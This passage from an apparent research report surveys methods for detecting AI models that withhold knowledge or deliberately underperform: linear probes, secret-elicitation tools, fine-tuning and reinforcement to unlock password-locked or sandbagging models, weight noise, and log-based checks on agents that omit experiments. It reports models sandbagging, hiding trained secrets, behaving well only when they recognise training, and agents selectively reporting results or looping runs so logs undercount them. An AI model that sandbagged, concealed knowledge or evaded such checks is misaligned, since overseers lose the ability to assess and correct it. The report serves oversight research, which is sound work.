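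The answer depends on the choice of $\mathcal V$. Hewitt and colleagues treat that choice as a hypothesis about how a model stores a property. One argument for linear probes is that a model's later layers also start by taking weighted sums of the activity, so they could extract whatever a linear probe can. Simple sets of rules are also easier to work with. Xu and colleagues show that four times as many examples halve the bound on the estimation error for typical simple sets, while a very flexible set can overfit.

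### Reading or computing?

Even a simple probe may learn to do the task itself instead of reading the model's answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, then gave every word a random tag and trained probes to predict those tags. ELMo's training did not involve the random tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The second probe's high score on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, because it scored nearly as well on the random tags.

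For the code scanner, the overseer could randomly label each software library "flawed" or "sound", then give each program the label of the library it uses. If a probe can learn these labels, it could also have learned which libraries tend to have bugs, without detecting any verdict in the scanner's activity.

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorisation is part of knowing a language, and that the most accurate probe gives the best estimate of mutual information. That is right if the goal is to estimate mutual information, but here mutual information would be the same for the weak and the concealing model. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on random tags, even though the paper's other tests suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper also questions whether random tags guarantee that the activity holds no information about them.

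A more direct control is to train the same kind of probe on the activity of a small model that can't find flaws. If that probe reaches 84%, a score of 85% on the suspect is almost no evidence that the suspect found the flaws. The overseer can also train a probe on the suspect's first layer, before much processing has happened. Baselines like these can account for most of a probe's success. Pimentel and colleagues tested probes on grammatical relations in eleven languages and found that activity from BERT, another early language model, gave at most 12% more information than word vectors that ignore context.

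The test programs also have to be unrelated to the training programs, since a probe can recognise a second version of the same file.

### Facts that models hold but don't produce

Gekhman and colleagues found an average gap of 40% between a probe and the model's own probabilities, using an unusually demanding comparison. They defined knowledge of a fact as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scores higher. They compared the probe with the best of three scores available from outside the model: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether a candidate is correct. They trained the probe on facts separate from the test facts, taken mostly from questions the model had answered correctly, so that the labels would match something the model knew.

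When asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine, Gemma 2 9B gave the wrong answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The test used two right and four wrong candidate answers, which make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The answer's probability ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, the "True" test in five, and the probe in all eight.

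The "True" test was the best outside score in every setting, which is why Llama's gap was only 14%. An overseer who compares a probe with the model's first answer, without asking the model to check candidate answers, will therefore overestimate how much information only the probe can reveal.

Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. Using the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates whenever the model hadn't produced it raised accuracy to 32.0%.

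These models had no evident reason to hide who wrote a book or made a bus. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt may draw out knowledge that seems visible only in the internals. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for recall failures by giving the model only the first token of the answer and letting it finish. As a control, it also supplies the first tokens of wrong answers that were equally likely beforehand.

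*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) studies a case closer to concealment, in which models answer truthfully in "Alice" contexts and make systematic errors in "Bob" contexts. Probes trained only on easy questions in Alice contexts recovered much of the truth on hard questions in Bob contexts. This result suggests that labels for simple programs can still be useful to an overseer who can verify only those programs.

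### Knowledge that models were trained not to state

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret and deny knowing it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. The researchers first checked that the models could use their secrets. For example, they asked the third model questions whose right answer depended on gender, and it did much better than the original model.

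They then had a smaller model act as auditor and gave it a transcript and readings from the secret-keeper's internal activity. One tool, the *logit lens*, converts activity from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from that layer. These readings made the auditor better at guessing the secret in most settings. Logit lens readings from the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret, generally didn't help, so the tool was not just extracting clues from the prompt.

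An earlier draft reported larger gains, but the researchers had trained two of the models almost entirely on material related to their secrets, which left traces of the secrets throughout the models' activity. When the researchers retrained those two models with ten times as much unrelated chat, the tools became less effective. Other tests on narrowly trained model organisms probably overstate gains in the same way.

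*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) avoided this problem by studying Qwen models, which their Chinese developers had trained to censor politically sensitive topics. The team wrote 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. Across ten answers per question, the smaller Qwen model stated 26% of the facts. After brief training on honesty in unrelated subjects, it stated 73%. The training data contained none of the facts, so the model must have held them already.

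They also trained a linear probe on 306 pairs of statements. Each pair contained the same assistant sentence twice, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. The probe could distinguish true from false answers about censored topics. This test was not fully independent of the training setup, because the researchers chose the instructions and the layer partly by performance on ten censored questions.

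Simply asking the model often worked as well as using a probe, or better. When the researchers showed a Qwen model its own answer as if another model had written it, the model judged its accuracy almost as well as an uncensored model did. The probe was less accurate than this self-judgment on the larger Qwen model and about as accurate on the smaller one. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It elicits a model's belief, pressures the model to answer differently, and tests whether a probe can detect if the answer matches the belief. For Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, its best linear method and the model's self-report were both nearly perfect. On the 2-billion-parameter version, the probe did better than self-report. Probes would matter more for a model that also lies in its follow-up answers, which the censored models mostly didn't do when judging an answer as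 someone else's.

### Present, usable or withheld

A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can read, but the model may never have put that information together. Suppose a scanner's internal activity represents a program's age and its choice of library, and these together predict flaws with 85% accuracy. The probe can combine them even if the model never does, in which case the model's weak reports would be honest.

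Showing that a model can use the information takes a different experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) records activity while a model reasons in writing, then inserts single states from that activity into a run where the same model has to answer immediately. On average, only 17% of the inserted states led Llama 3.1 8B to the right answer, compared with 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A successful insertion shows that the model can use that state, but not that it had the same information when it answered immediately without help.

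An overseer could adapt this method to the scanner. While the model decides which programs to patch, they would alter the part of its activity that the probe reads. If its choices change accordingly, the model was probably using that information. If the same information is present and usable when the model writes its report, but the report omits it, the model is withholding it.

| Experiment | Is the information present? | Can the model use it? | Is the model withholding it? |
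|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on factual questions | Yes | Partly, when judging a candidate answer | Not shown |
| Reasoning states inserted into a direct answer | Yes, in the written reasoning | Yes, when an insertion succeeds | Not tested |
| "Alice" and "Bob" contexts | Yes | Yes, in Alice's contexts | Yes, by design |
| Secret word, instruction or gender | Yes | Yes, other answers depend on it | Yes, by design |
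| Censored Qwen models | Yes | Yes, they sometimes state the facts | Yes for many facts, though failed recall may explain others |

### When a probe finds nothing

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran proves that probes give one-sided evidence. If a probe produces different outputs for a flawed program and its patched version, the model's activity must differ between them. If the outputs are the same, the activity may also be the same, or the probe may be giving the same output for different activity. A probe can therefore prove that a distinction is absent only if it loses no information from the activity it reads. The linear probe given only $a$ and $b$ output 50% for every program, although the settings contained the full answer.

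The positive half of this result does not by itself show that a model understands code. If different inputs always produce different activity, even a model that understands no code will have different activity for every program. Evidence of knowledge has to come from the simplicity of the probe and from the controls. The negative half is also hard to use, because a probe that lost no information would always find some difference.

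In experiments, tools have missed information that the model was known to hold. Casademunt and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, which break activity into features that people can label, and found little about the censored facts. Cywiński and colleagues found that their tools for reading internal activity worked less well when the model was asked directly for the secret. A model can refuse such a question without retrieving the secret, so the secret may not appear in the activity at all. The overseer should therefore record activity while the model does work that requires the knowledge, such as patching programs.

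Training a model to read internal activity can also create blind spots. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's activity in plain English. The oracle outperformed the other interpretability tools tested on models that keep secrets. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that further training on activity from models with a secret word can leave an oracle unable to detect particular concepts, instead of making it a better specialist.

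### From induced lies to natural ones

An overseer who knows the answers for a representative sample of the programs in question can train and test a probe on that sample. Usually, though, the known answers come from easier programs or from models that researchers told to lie, so the probe has to work on cases unlike those it was trained on.

If the training examples all come from honest answers, the model's output matches the truth, and the probe may learn to predict either one, which is the reporter problem again. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on cooperative contexts read the true answer from the middle layers when the model deceived, but gave the opposite answer in later layers. A probe that is reliably wrong still carries information, so a score below chance doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. The paper recommends training on both honest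 and deceptive contexts where labels exist, then testing one fixed probe across all conditions.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth or lying in Llama-3.3-70B also work on other kinds. Results are given as AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind it was trained on, but one trained on an unusual kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary kinds of truth. Training on all the kinds together worked well on all of them, so a general signal exists, but a probe trained on one kind may not find it.

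*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists features that earlier probes had learned in place of truth, including negation, writing style and how probable the text was. Probes also do worse when trained on text that the model didn't write. The eight earlier probes tested in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) were all linear and differed mainly in their training data, so an overseer should examine a probe's training data before its design. A probe for sandbagging could likewise learn to recognise ordinary weakness instead of deliberate underperformance. To reduce that risk, Taylor and colleagues kept only training questions that a model normally answered correctly but got wrong when told to underperform.

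The largest drop appears in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). Its detectors had overall AUROCs of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Those figures combined lies the researchers instructed the models to tell with unprompted lies. At the threshold used in practice, the detectors flagged only 9% of the smaller model's unprompted lies and 2% of the larger model's. According to the paper, the missed lies were subtle, so the detector may not be broken. But withheld findings are likely to be subtle too, and an overseer who saw only the 0.98 AUROC would expect to catch nearly all of them.

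## Retraining or perturbing the model to recover withheld ability

Questions and probes leave the model unchanged. An overseer who can alter the weights can also change the model until it stops withholding and then repeat the test. The imitation theorem in *What Lies Beyond Perception* doesn't apply to the changed model.

In the flaw example, the report's table is $\nu=\mu Q$, where $\mu$ describes the model's own verdict, which is right 90% of the time, and $Q$ flips one verdict in four. The overseer wants to change $Q$ so that the model reports its verdicts unflipped, while leaving $\mu$ the same. This would raise the score from 70% to 90%. An honestly weak model has no flipping to remove, so its score should stay at 70%. But training can also improve an honest model's $\mu$, and noise can damage the $\mu$ of a model that is concealing its ability.

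### What held-out facts can prove

The cleanest evidence comes from facts that nobody could guess from one another. Suppose a model gets 30% of four-option questions about such facts right. The overseer trains it on the answers to some of the questions, and its score on the others jumps to 80%. Write $Y$ for the held-out answers, $T$ for the training examples, and $\theta$ and $\theta'$ for the weights before and after. Retraining only processes $\theta$ and $T$, so the data-processing inequality gives

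$$I(Y;\theta')\le I(Y;\theta,T)=I(Y;T)+I(Y;\theta\mid T)$$

If the training examples T contain no information about the held-out answers Y, $I(Y;T)$ is zero. Any information the retrained model has about those answers must then come from what the original weights add to the examples. For 100 held-out questions, each with four equally likely options, a score of 80% requires at least 96 bits of information about the answers, while 30% requires only about 1 bit.

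Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, used this argument to test unlearning methods, which try to delete dangerous knowledge from a model. They applied three such methods to Llama 3 8B, retrained it on 628 questions whose answers it was supposed to have forgotten, and tested it on 157 others. One set of questions asked for the years of major twentieth-century events. On knowledge from the model's original training, the retrained models were at least 88% as accurate as the original model after the same retraining. So the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than deleted them. Retraining on one group of facts probably recovered the other because the methods had suppressed both in much the same way.

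As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years. A model that had never learned these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the held-out ones after retraining. They also taught a model the birth years, then trained it to hide some of them while still giving others. It got 35% of the hidden birth years right, and retraining raised that to 83%.

A failed recovery proves much less than a successful one. When the model had learned the birthdays in an extra round of training, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Those methods may have deleted the information, since knowledge added late can be easy to remove. But Deeb and Roger warn that retraining may fail if a model hides each fact in a separate part of its weights.

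Retraining can restore lost performance even when the training data is unrelated to the forgotten subject. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) restored it almost completely this way.

The argument shows that the weights contained the facts, but not that the model could have used them before retraining. Retraining may also fix honest failures of recall, like those Calderon and colleagues found. An overseer who alleges withholding therefore also needs evidence that the model could recall the fact before retraining, such as the model acting on it in another task.

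### When training can teach the skill

Finding a flaw in one program teaches a model something about finding flaws in the next. For a skill like this, $I(Y;T)$ is not zero, so the argument no longer rules out that the examples taught the model everything it gained. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that, for this reason, their method doesn't cover abilities such as coding.

The overseer can still ask how much the examples taught. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure in bits. Show the model one example at a time, and before each update record its surprise at the right label, $\ell=-\log_2$ of the probability it gave that label. Then subtract the finished model's average surprise on new cases, $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$, once for each example:

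$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Suppose retraining raises a flaw scanner's accuracy from 70% to 90%, and its stated probabilities are calibrated throughout. Its average surprise per label falls from 0.88 bits to 0.47. If the scanner was flipping some of its answers and the first example stops this, only that label carries the extra 0.41 bits of surprise, so the expected total extra is 0.41 bits. If the scanner has to learn the skill, and its surprise falls steadily over 1,000 programs, the total extra is about 206 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but 0.41 bits is far too little information to describe what flaws look like.

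If only one of 1,024 equally likely candidate rules predicts a flaw in a program, a label confirming the flaw removes all 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule. Donoway and colleagues suggest that a label can also do this on average, which is wrong because mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty of the label. They are still right that an example can pick out a rule quickly only if the model already has that rule among its candidates.

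Training on random labels is a simple check on the measure. Nothing in those labels generalises, so the total should be near zero. Another precaution is to score only the answer itself, because models learn a required answer format quickly, and that early gain can be mistaken for a hidden ability.

A small total suggests the ability was already there, but not that the model was hiding it. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, finds that a few bits in a single example can recover a large share of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10–100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gain from fine-tuning. These studies concern dormant abilities in general, so an honest model may also improve substantially after a tiny change.

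### A few good demonstrations

In the standard experiment on recovery, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, 2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password by *supervised fine-tuning*, further training on example answers.

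For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer is only a letter. Training on one locked subject also unlocked others, even those with different passwords. Training on a subject that the researchers had never locked was not very effective, so overseers have to include tasks where they suspect withholding.

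The demonstrations also have to be good. Locked models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself but often remained far below their hidden ability, however many answers they saw. An overseer who relied only on this training would often underestimate what the model can do.

These locks may be unusually easy to break, because the researchers added them at the end of training. In a toy version with small models, locks present from the start of training took 2–4 times as much data to undo. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues later trained models with a different kind of lock to make the test harder (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025). Fine-tuning still worked best, according to a summary of the paper. Showing worked examples in the prompt, or writing the start of the model's answer for it, worked moderately well, and steering the model's internal activity did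 not work.

### When the supervisor is weaker than the model

*Reinforcement learning* needs only someone who can grade the task, whereas good demonstrations need someone who can do it. The model tries answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, so it can't strengthen an answer the model never tries. If a model answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, a round of 640 attempts will average fewer than one right answer. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning recovered much of the coding ability but did poorly on maths when the locked model imitated one that could barely do maths.

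The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a 2026 study by researchers from the MATS program, Redwood Research, Oxford and Anthropic that combined the two kinds of training. One team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases on olympiad maths, science questions and programming. A second team tried to recover the model's ability using only ten verified answers and two weaker supervisors, GPT-4o-mini and the still weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

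| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's answers | 85–94% |
| Fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 8B's answers | 40% on maths |
| Fine-tuning on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| Reinforcement alone, with a weak grader | Almost none on maths |
| Fine-tuning on a weak supervisor's answers, then reinforcement | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

With reinforcement alone, the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the grader. Reinforcement on the ten verified answers also failed, because the model rarely tried anything but its usual wrong answers. Fine-tuning before reinforcement broke this habit, even when the example answers were poor, and the model then produced enough right answers for reinforcement to strengthen. Fine-tuning on the ten verified answers alone worked nearly as well, so an overseer who can get even a handful of verified answers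 should do so before building a grading system.

A model may also resist being trained to show an ability.

### Training and use have to look alike

These results depend on the model being unable to tell training from ordinary use. If it can tell, and answers correctly whenever it recognises training, there are no mistakes for training to correct, so its behaviour elsewhere need not change. The Decoder reports that when the first team gave its model clues about which phase it was in, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% on maths and from 99% to 60% on science. In some runs, fine-tuning reduced the underperformance, but reinforcement learning partly brought it back as the model learned to do well only in training.

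The overseer should therefore train the model with the same system prompt, formatting and context it has in use, and measure recovery under those conditions. The overseer should also check the training log to see whether the model answered the verified training questions correctly before any update. If it did, but it fails similar questions in use, that gap is itself evidence of withholding.

*An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes a case where recovery depended on the model being told to underperform during training as well as testing. The researchers instructed a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to fail olympiad maths problems, then trained it on other tasks with answers from a weaker model. Training on either coding solutions or pirate-style chat restored much of its maths performance when the instruction was present in both training and testing.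 Neither worked when the instruction appeared only in testing.

Two other methods worked in that harder case. One trained the model to answer requests for faulty code with ordinary solutions, in the hope that it would learn to refuse such requests. The other, a control, trained it to give ordinary solutions when told to write its code comments like a pirate. Because the control also worked, the training must have taught the model to ignore instructions in general. The recovered maths scores are still evidence of ability, but a model that withheld for its own reasons would have no instruction to ignore, so the same training might not affect it.

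Training can also hide ability. In the same study, some training made the model worse at maths even under honest instructions, because the example answers contradicted the plans in the model's own reasoning. If a score doesn't rise after retraining, this kind of damage may be the reason.

### Adding noise to the weights

Noise requires no demonstrations, only a test with an answer key. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add random numbers from a bell curve to a model's weights and run the test again. They raise the curve's standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and repeat the whole sweep five times, so 500 noised copies take the test. The result is an improvement ratio,

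$$\phi=\frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the original score and $m$ the best score of any noised copy. Random damage should rarely improve an honest model, so its ratio should stay close to 1. In a model that underperforms on purpose, some of the noise may disrupt the underperformance and leave the skill mostly intact.

| Setting | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio when answering normally |
|---|---|---|
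| A prompt tells the model to answer wrongly | 1.18 to 10.29 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| A password lock hides the ability | 3.12 and 5.00, for two models | 1.01 and 1.00, with the password |
| A note in the files gives a reason to underperform | 1.52, for one model | 1.08, with a note that penalises poor scores |

In the third setting, Mistral Large received a prompt to do its best on maths problems, along with files containing a developer's note that the company would not deploy a model that did too well. The model got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two noised copies got all of them right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. This is the most realistic of the three settings because nobody told the model to fail, but the result comes from one model and 30 problems.

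A simple classifier trained on other models' ratios could label a new model's ratios as underperforming or normal with 96% accuracy. Two features of the ratio give an overseer reason to be cautious about that figure.

Taking the best of many runs inflates the ratio. Suppose an honest model has a 70% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly. The best of 500 independent runs would score about 80%, a ratio of 1.14. Real noised copies share most of their answers, so the inflation is smaller. The overseer can remove it by choosing the best copy on half of the questions and scoring that copy on the other half.

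The ratio also exaggerates rises from very low scores. The largest ratio, 10.29, came from Phi-3-medium on school science questions. No score can exceed 100%, so the original score must have been below 10%. On a four-option test, noise that destroyed both the skill and the instruction would leave the model guessing, which would raise its score to about 25%. That would multiply the score by more than two and a half without recovering any knowledge, so only a rise above chance shows recovered ability.

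Taylor and colleagues, who tried noise after their auditing game, found the results ambiguous and saw false alarms.

### What if the skill breaks first?

In Mahran's account of these results, a model that conceals an ability has to recognise a trigger, such as an instruction or a missing password, and link it to a worse answer. Each of these steps fails at some level of noise, as does each part of the skill itself. Once either step fails, the model answers as it would at the same level of noise if it were not concealing anything.

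Suppose the concealing scanner shows 70% accuracy but could reach 90%. If noise breaks the concealment while the model can still reach 85%, its score rises to 85%. If the noise has already cut the accuracy it can reach to 60% by then, the score never rises above 70% and the test misses the concealment. Tice and colleagues raise the same worry about harder benchmarks, which may depend on more fragile skills. They tested mostly on multiple-choice questions and school maths, so their detection rates may not hold for a long programming task.

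Mahran draws two predictions that Tice and colleagues did not test. The first is that noise restores the answers the model would give without the trigger, as well as its score. Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors, agree on only 82% of them. A noised model that has stopped concealing should agree far more often with the answers it would give without the trigger. The second is that the rise in score shrinks as a task needs more layers of processing, and grows as the trigger takes up a smaller share of the input or weights. To test both, researchers would need to give the same noised models each question with and without the trigger, on tasks that need progressively more layers.

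Third, Mahran expects that if better prompts or tools leave the concealment in place, using more of them will not improve detection, but a sharper evaluator might.

### Choosing a method and an honest comparison

| Method | What the overseer needs | Cost | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on some facts, testing on others | Training access and facts that reveal nothing about each other | A training run, repeated with different settings | Hidden links between the facts, or repaired recall |
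| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Training access and one or more good answers | A short training run for each task | Training teaches the skill or the answer format |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement | Training access and a weaker model to answer and grade | Two stages of training, with many sampled answers | Reinforcement teaches the skill |
| Weight noise | Permission to alter the weights, and a test with known answers | Hundreds of test runs but no training | Picking the best of many noisy scores |

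For factual knowledge, testing the retrained model on facts held out of its training gives the strongest evidence. For a skill, an overseer with good answers should start with a single demonstration, because each additional one makes it harder to argue that the model already had the ability. Adding noise to the model is worth trying when nobody can write a demonstration but the test has an answer key. Without a reliable key, the remaining option is to train with a weak supervisor, which requires at least a few verified questions to check whether accuracy has improved.

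Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release may not need to know why its score rose after retraining. If training on one demonstration gives the model a dangerous ability, anyone who obtains the weights can train it the same way. Accusing the model of withholding the ability, however, requires comparing it with an honest model.

The best comparison is an honestly weak model that starts with the same visible score as the suspect. The honest models in the noise experiments were mostly the same models answering at full strength, which left them little room to improve. A model that scores 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that scores 30% could more than triple its score. Low ratios among strong honest models are therefore little evidence of how weak ones would respond. For held-out facts, the comparison should be a model that never learned them, like the one that reached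 31.2% on the invented birthdays.

The comparison model has to receive the same demonstrations, noise levels and number of attempts, with the same rule for picking the best result. Suppose the suspect model rises from 70% to 90% after one demonstration and the honest model rises from 70% to 80%. Ordinary learning can then explain 10 of the suspect's 20 points, and a different honest model might have gained all 20. Even when a model is known to be hiding ability, the size of the rise is a poor measure of how much it withheld. One of Taylor and colleagues' sandbaggers gained about 35 points from a single demonstration, although its password unlocked only 13.

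## Checking a report for omissions against records the model does not control

Retraining can show that a model knows more than it reports, but not what a particular report leaves out. If an agent runs twenty experiments and describes only one, every sentence in its report can be true, and checking those sentences won't reveal the other nineteen. Economists have worked out when a reader can infer missing evidence from silence alone, and when the reader also needs to know what the reporter looked at.

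### When silence gives the result away

Suppose a flaw detector's accuracy is equally likely to be 60%, 70%, 80% or 90%, and an agent measures it. The agent can show the overseer the measurement or say nothing, but it can't forge one. It chooses whichever option leads the overseer to estimate a higher accuracy.

If the overseer took silence to mean the average, 75%, an agent with a result of 80% or 90% would show it. Silence would then come only from agents with 60% or 70%, so the overseer should lower the estimate to 65%. But then an agent with 70% does better by showing its result. Only agents with 60% would stay silent, so an overseer who follows this reasoning knows that silence means 60%.

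The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981, and UK AISI lists Milgrom's among the theories that might help predict what strategic models will reveal. The argument depends on the overseer knowing that the agent has a measurement and which results it would rather hide. The overseer also has to be suspicious, because an overseer who still treats silence as 75% will overrate every agent that hides a poor result.

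### When there may be nothing to report

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that omission survives if the reporter might have no evidence. Suppose the test crashes half the time and the overseer can't tell a crash from a withheld result. Out of eight typical agents, four have no measurement and the other four have one of the four results each. If the agents with 60% and 70% keep quiet, the overseer sees six silent agents, whose average accuracy is

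$$\frac{4\times 75+60+70}{6}\approx 72$$

An agent with a 70% result therefore gains by withholding it and letting the overseer suspect a crash, while an agent with 80% still reports its result. If the test crashes only one time in ten, only an agent with 60% withholds its result, and the overseer should estimate about 65% when no result is reported. As long as a crash is possible, an agent with the worst result gains by withholding it. The model that mentions half of the flaws it suspects benefits from the same ambiguity, since its silence might mean that it suspected nothing.

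A log that shows whether the test finished removes the ambiguity, even if it doesn't contain the result. If the log shows that the test finished and the agent says nothing about it, the first argument applies again and silence means 60%. So the overseer needs to know what the agent looked at, and can sometimes infer what it found. This inference assumes that the agent omits results strategically. A careless agent would leave out good results too, so the overseer would have to look up the result.

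### What an independent record rules out

A log like this is an independent record, and *What Lies Beyond Perception* gives Mahran's bound on what a model can still hide. The bound assumes that the overseer checks all the sources for consistency and that nothing disturbs the sources outside the model's control. The model can then pass off one situation as another exactly when those sources all give the same readings in both situations and its own report would normally differ between them.

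The overseer will reach the false conclusion only if every reading fits the false situation, including the readings the model can't change. If any of those doesn't fit, the false report fails the check. If they all fit, the model only has to write the report it would give in the false situation.

For example, an agent tests whether a new forecasting method beats an old one on 30 days of sensor data:

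| What happened | Final results file | Job log | Sensor's fault record |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, which showed a gain | Gain, 30 days | 1 run | No fault |
| Twenty runs, one of which showed a gain | Gain, 30 days | 20 runs | No fault |
| Two runs, the second without a day when the sensor failed | Gain, 29 days | 2 runs | Fault |
| Two runs, the second without a day that spoiled the gain | Gain, 29 days | 2 runs | No fault |

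An overseer who has only the results file can't tell whether a reported run was the agent's only run or the best of twenty. The job log shows how many runs there were. It doesn't show why the agent left out data, so the agent could still blame a faulty sensor for a day it dropped to improve the result. The sensor's fault record would show whether the sensor failed that day. A second copy of the job log would add nothing, and neither would a longer explanation from the agent, because the agent writes that as well as the report.

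Both of Mahran's conditions can fail. Overseers may collect logs without comparing them with the report. An agent can also influence a log it has no permission to edit. If the agent loops through twenty versions of the method inside one job, the job log will accurately show one run. The overseer can avoid this by counting the times the agent obtains a score from the test data instead of the number of jobs.

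Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two open-source systems that run experiments and write whole papers. They gave the systems an invented pattern-recognition task whose answers could not have appeared in their training data. When choosing what to report, both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores, even if the training or validation results were weak. Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect this and three other kinds of flaw. It was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the final paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. Access to the records improved detection, but an auditor can still misread them.

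### Twenty analyses, one success

The number of runs matters because it changes what a reported success means. Suppose an agent tries 20 independent analyses of data that contain no real effect, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to find one. On average one will succeed, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

An agent that reports only its successes will therefore have something to report almost two times in three.

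Suppose a single planned analysis would succeed 80% of the time if an effect is real and 5% of the time if it isn't. A success is then 16 times as likely if the effect is real. But if the agent ran 20 independent analyses and would have reported any success, it had a 64% chance of finding one to report even with no real effect. Its report of a success is therefore at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as likely if the effect is real. An overseer who initially gave the effect a 10% chance should raise that to 64% after the planned analysis but to no more than 15% after the selected one, even though the report could describe both results in the same words.

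These figures assume independent analyses. Twenty variations on one analysis of the same data tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance of a false success is below 64%, though usually well above 5%.

Once the overseer knows how many analyses were run, a simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by that number. With 20 analyses, the threshold becomes 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false success back to just under 5%. In one task from the benchmark *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a supervisor tells the agent to report only the one significant result out of 12 experiments, which has a p-value of 0.031. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least that extreme if there is no effect.) The corrected threshold is 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. If none of the effects were real, at least one of 12 independent experiments would have a p-value of 0.031 or lower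 about 31% of the time.

The overseer can also use the successes and failures together to judge whether any of the effects is real. If none of the 20 is real, four or more analyses will succeed only 1.6% of the time, so four successes out of 20 are good evidence that at least one effect exists. They would not be good evidence if the overseer didn't know how many analyses were run.

### Fixing the list and keeping the count

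Before the agent starts, the overseer should write down which analyses the agent will run, on which data and how many times, what would justify excluding data, and how the results will determine the verdict. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices that researchers who experiment on AI agents can make after seeing results if they have no such plan. They can switch model versions, reword prompts, retry failed responses only when that improves the score, or run pilot studies that they never disclose. An agent that runs evaluations has the same choices.

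The rule for reaching a verdict is easy to forget because it isn't part of the statistics. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026), a blog post for software developers, describes a study in which prompts that favoured a hypothesis raised the share of supportive verdicts from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistical analysis but left out some of the rules for judging the results.

The system that runs the code should log each run as it happens, and the agent should have no permission to edit or delete the log. Each entry, including those for runs that crashed, should record the time, the version of the code, the data used and any score. The overseer can then compare the analyses they planned, the runs in the log and the runs in the report. Every logged run should appear in the report or belong to a category that the overseer agreed to exclude beforehand, such as runs that crashed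 before producing a score. Without that prior agreement, the agent could reclassify an unwelcome result as a trial run.

The log should also include the conversation with the user, because the user may share responsibility for an omission. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff test product changes. In some sessions the agent recommended removing data from unfavourable days, and some users got a significant result by asking it to find any seven-day period that had one. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across many measures or time periods, exclusions added afterwards, and experiments extended after someone had seen the results.

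### Signs of selection when there is no log

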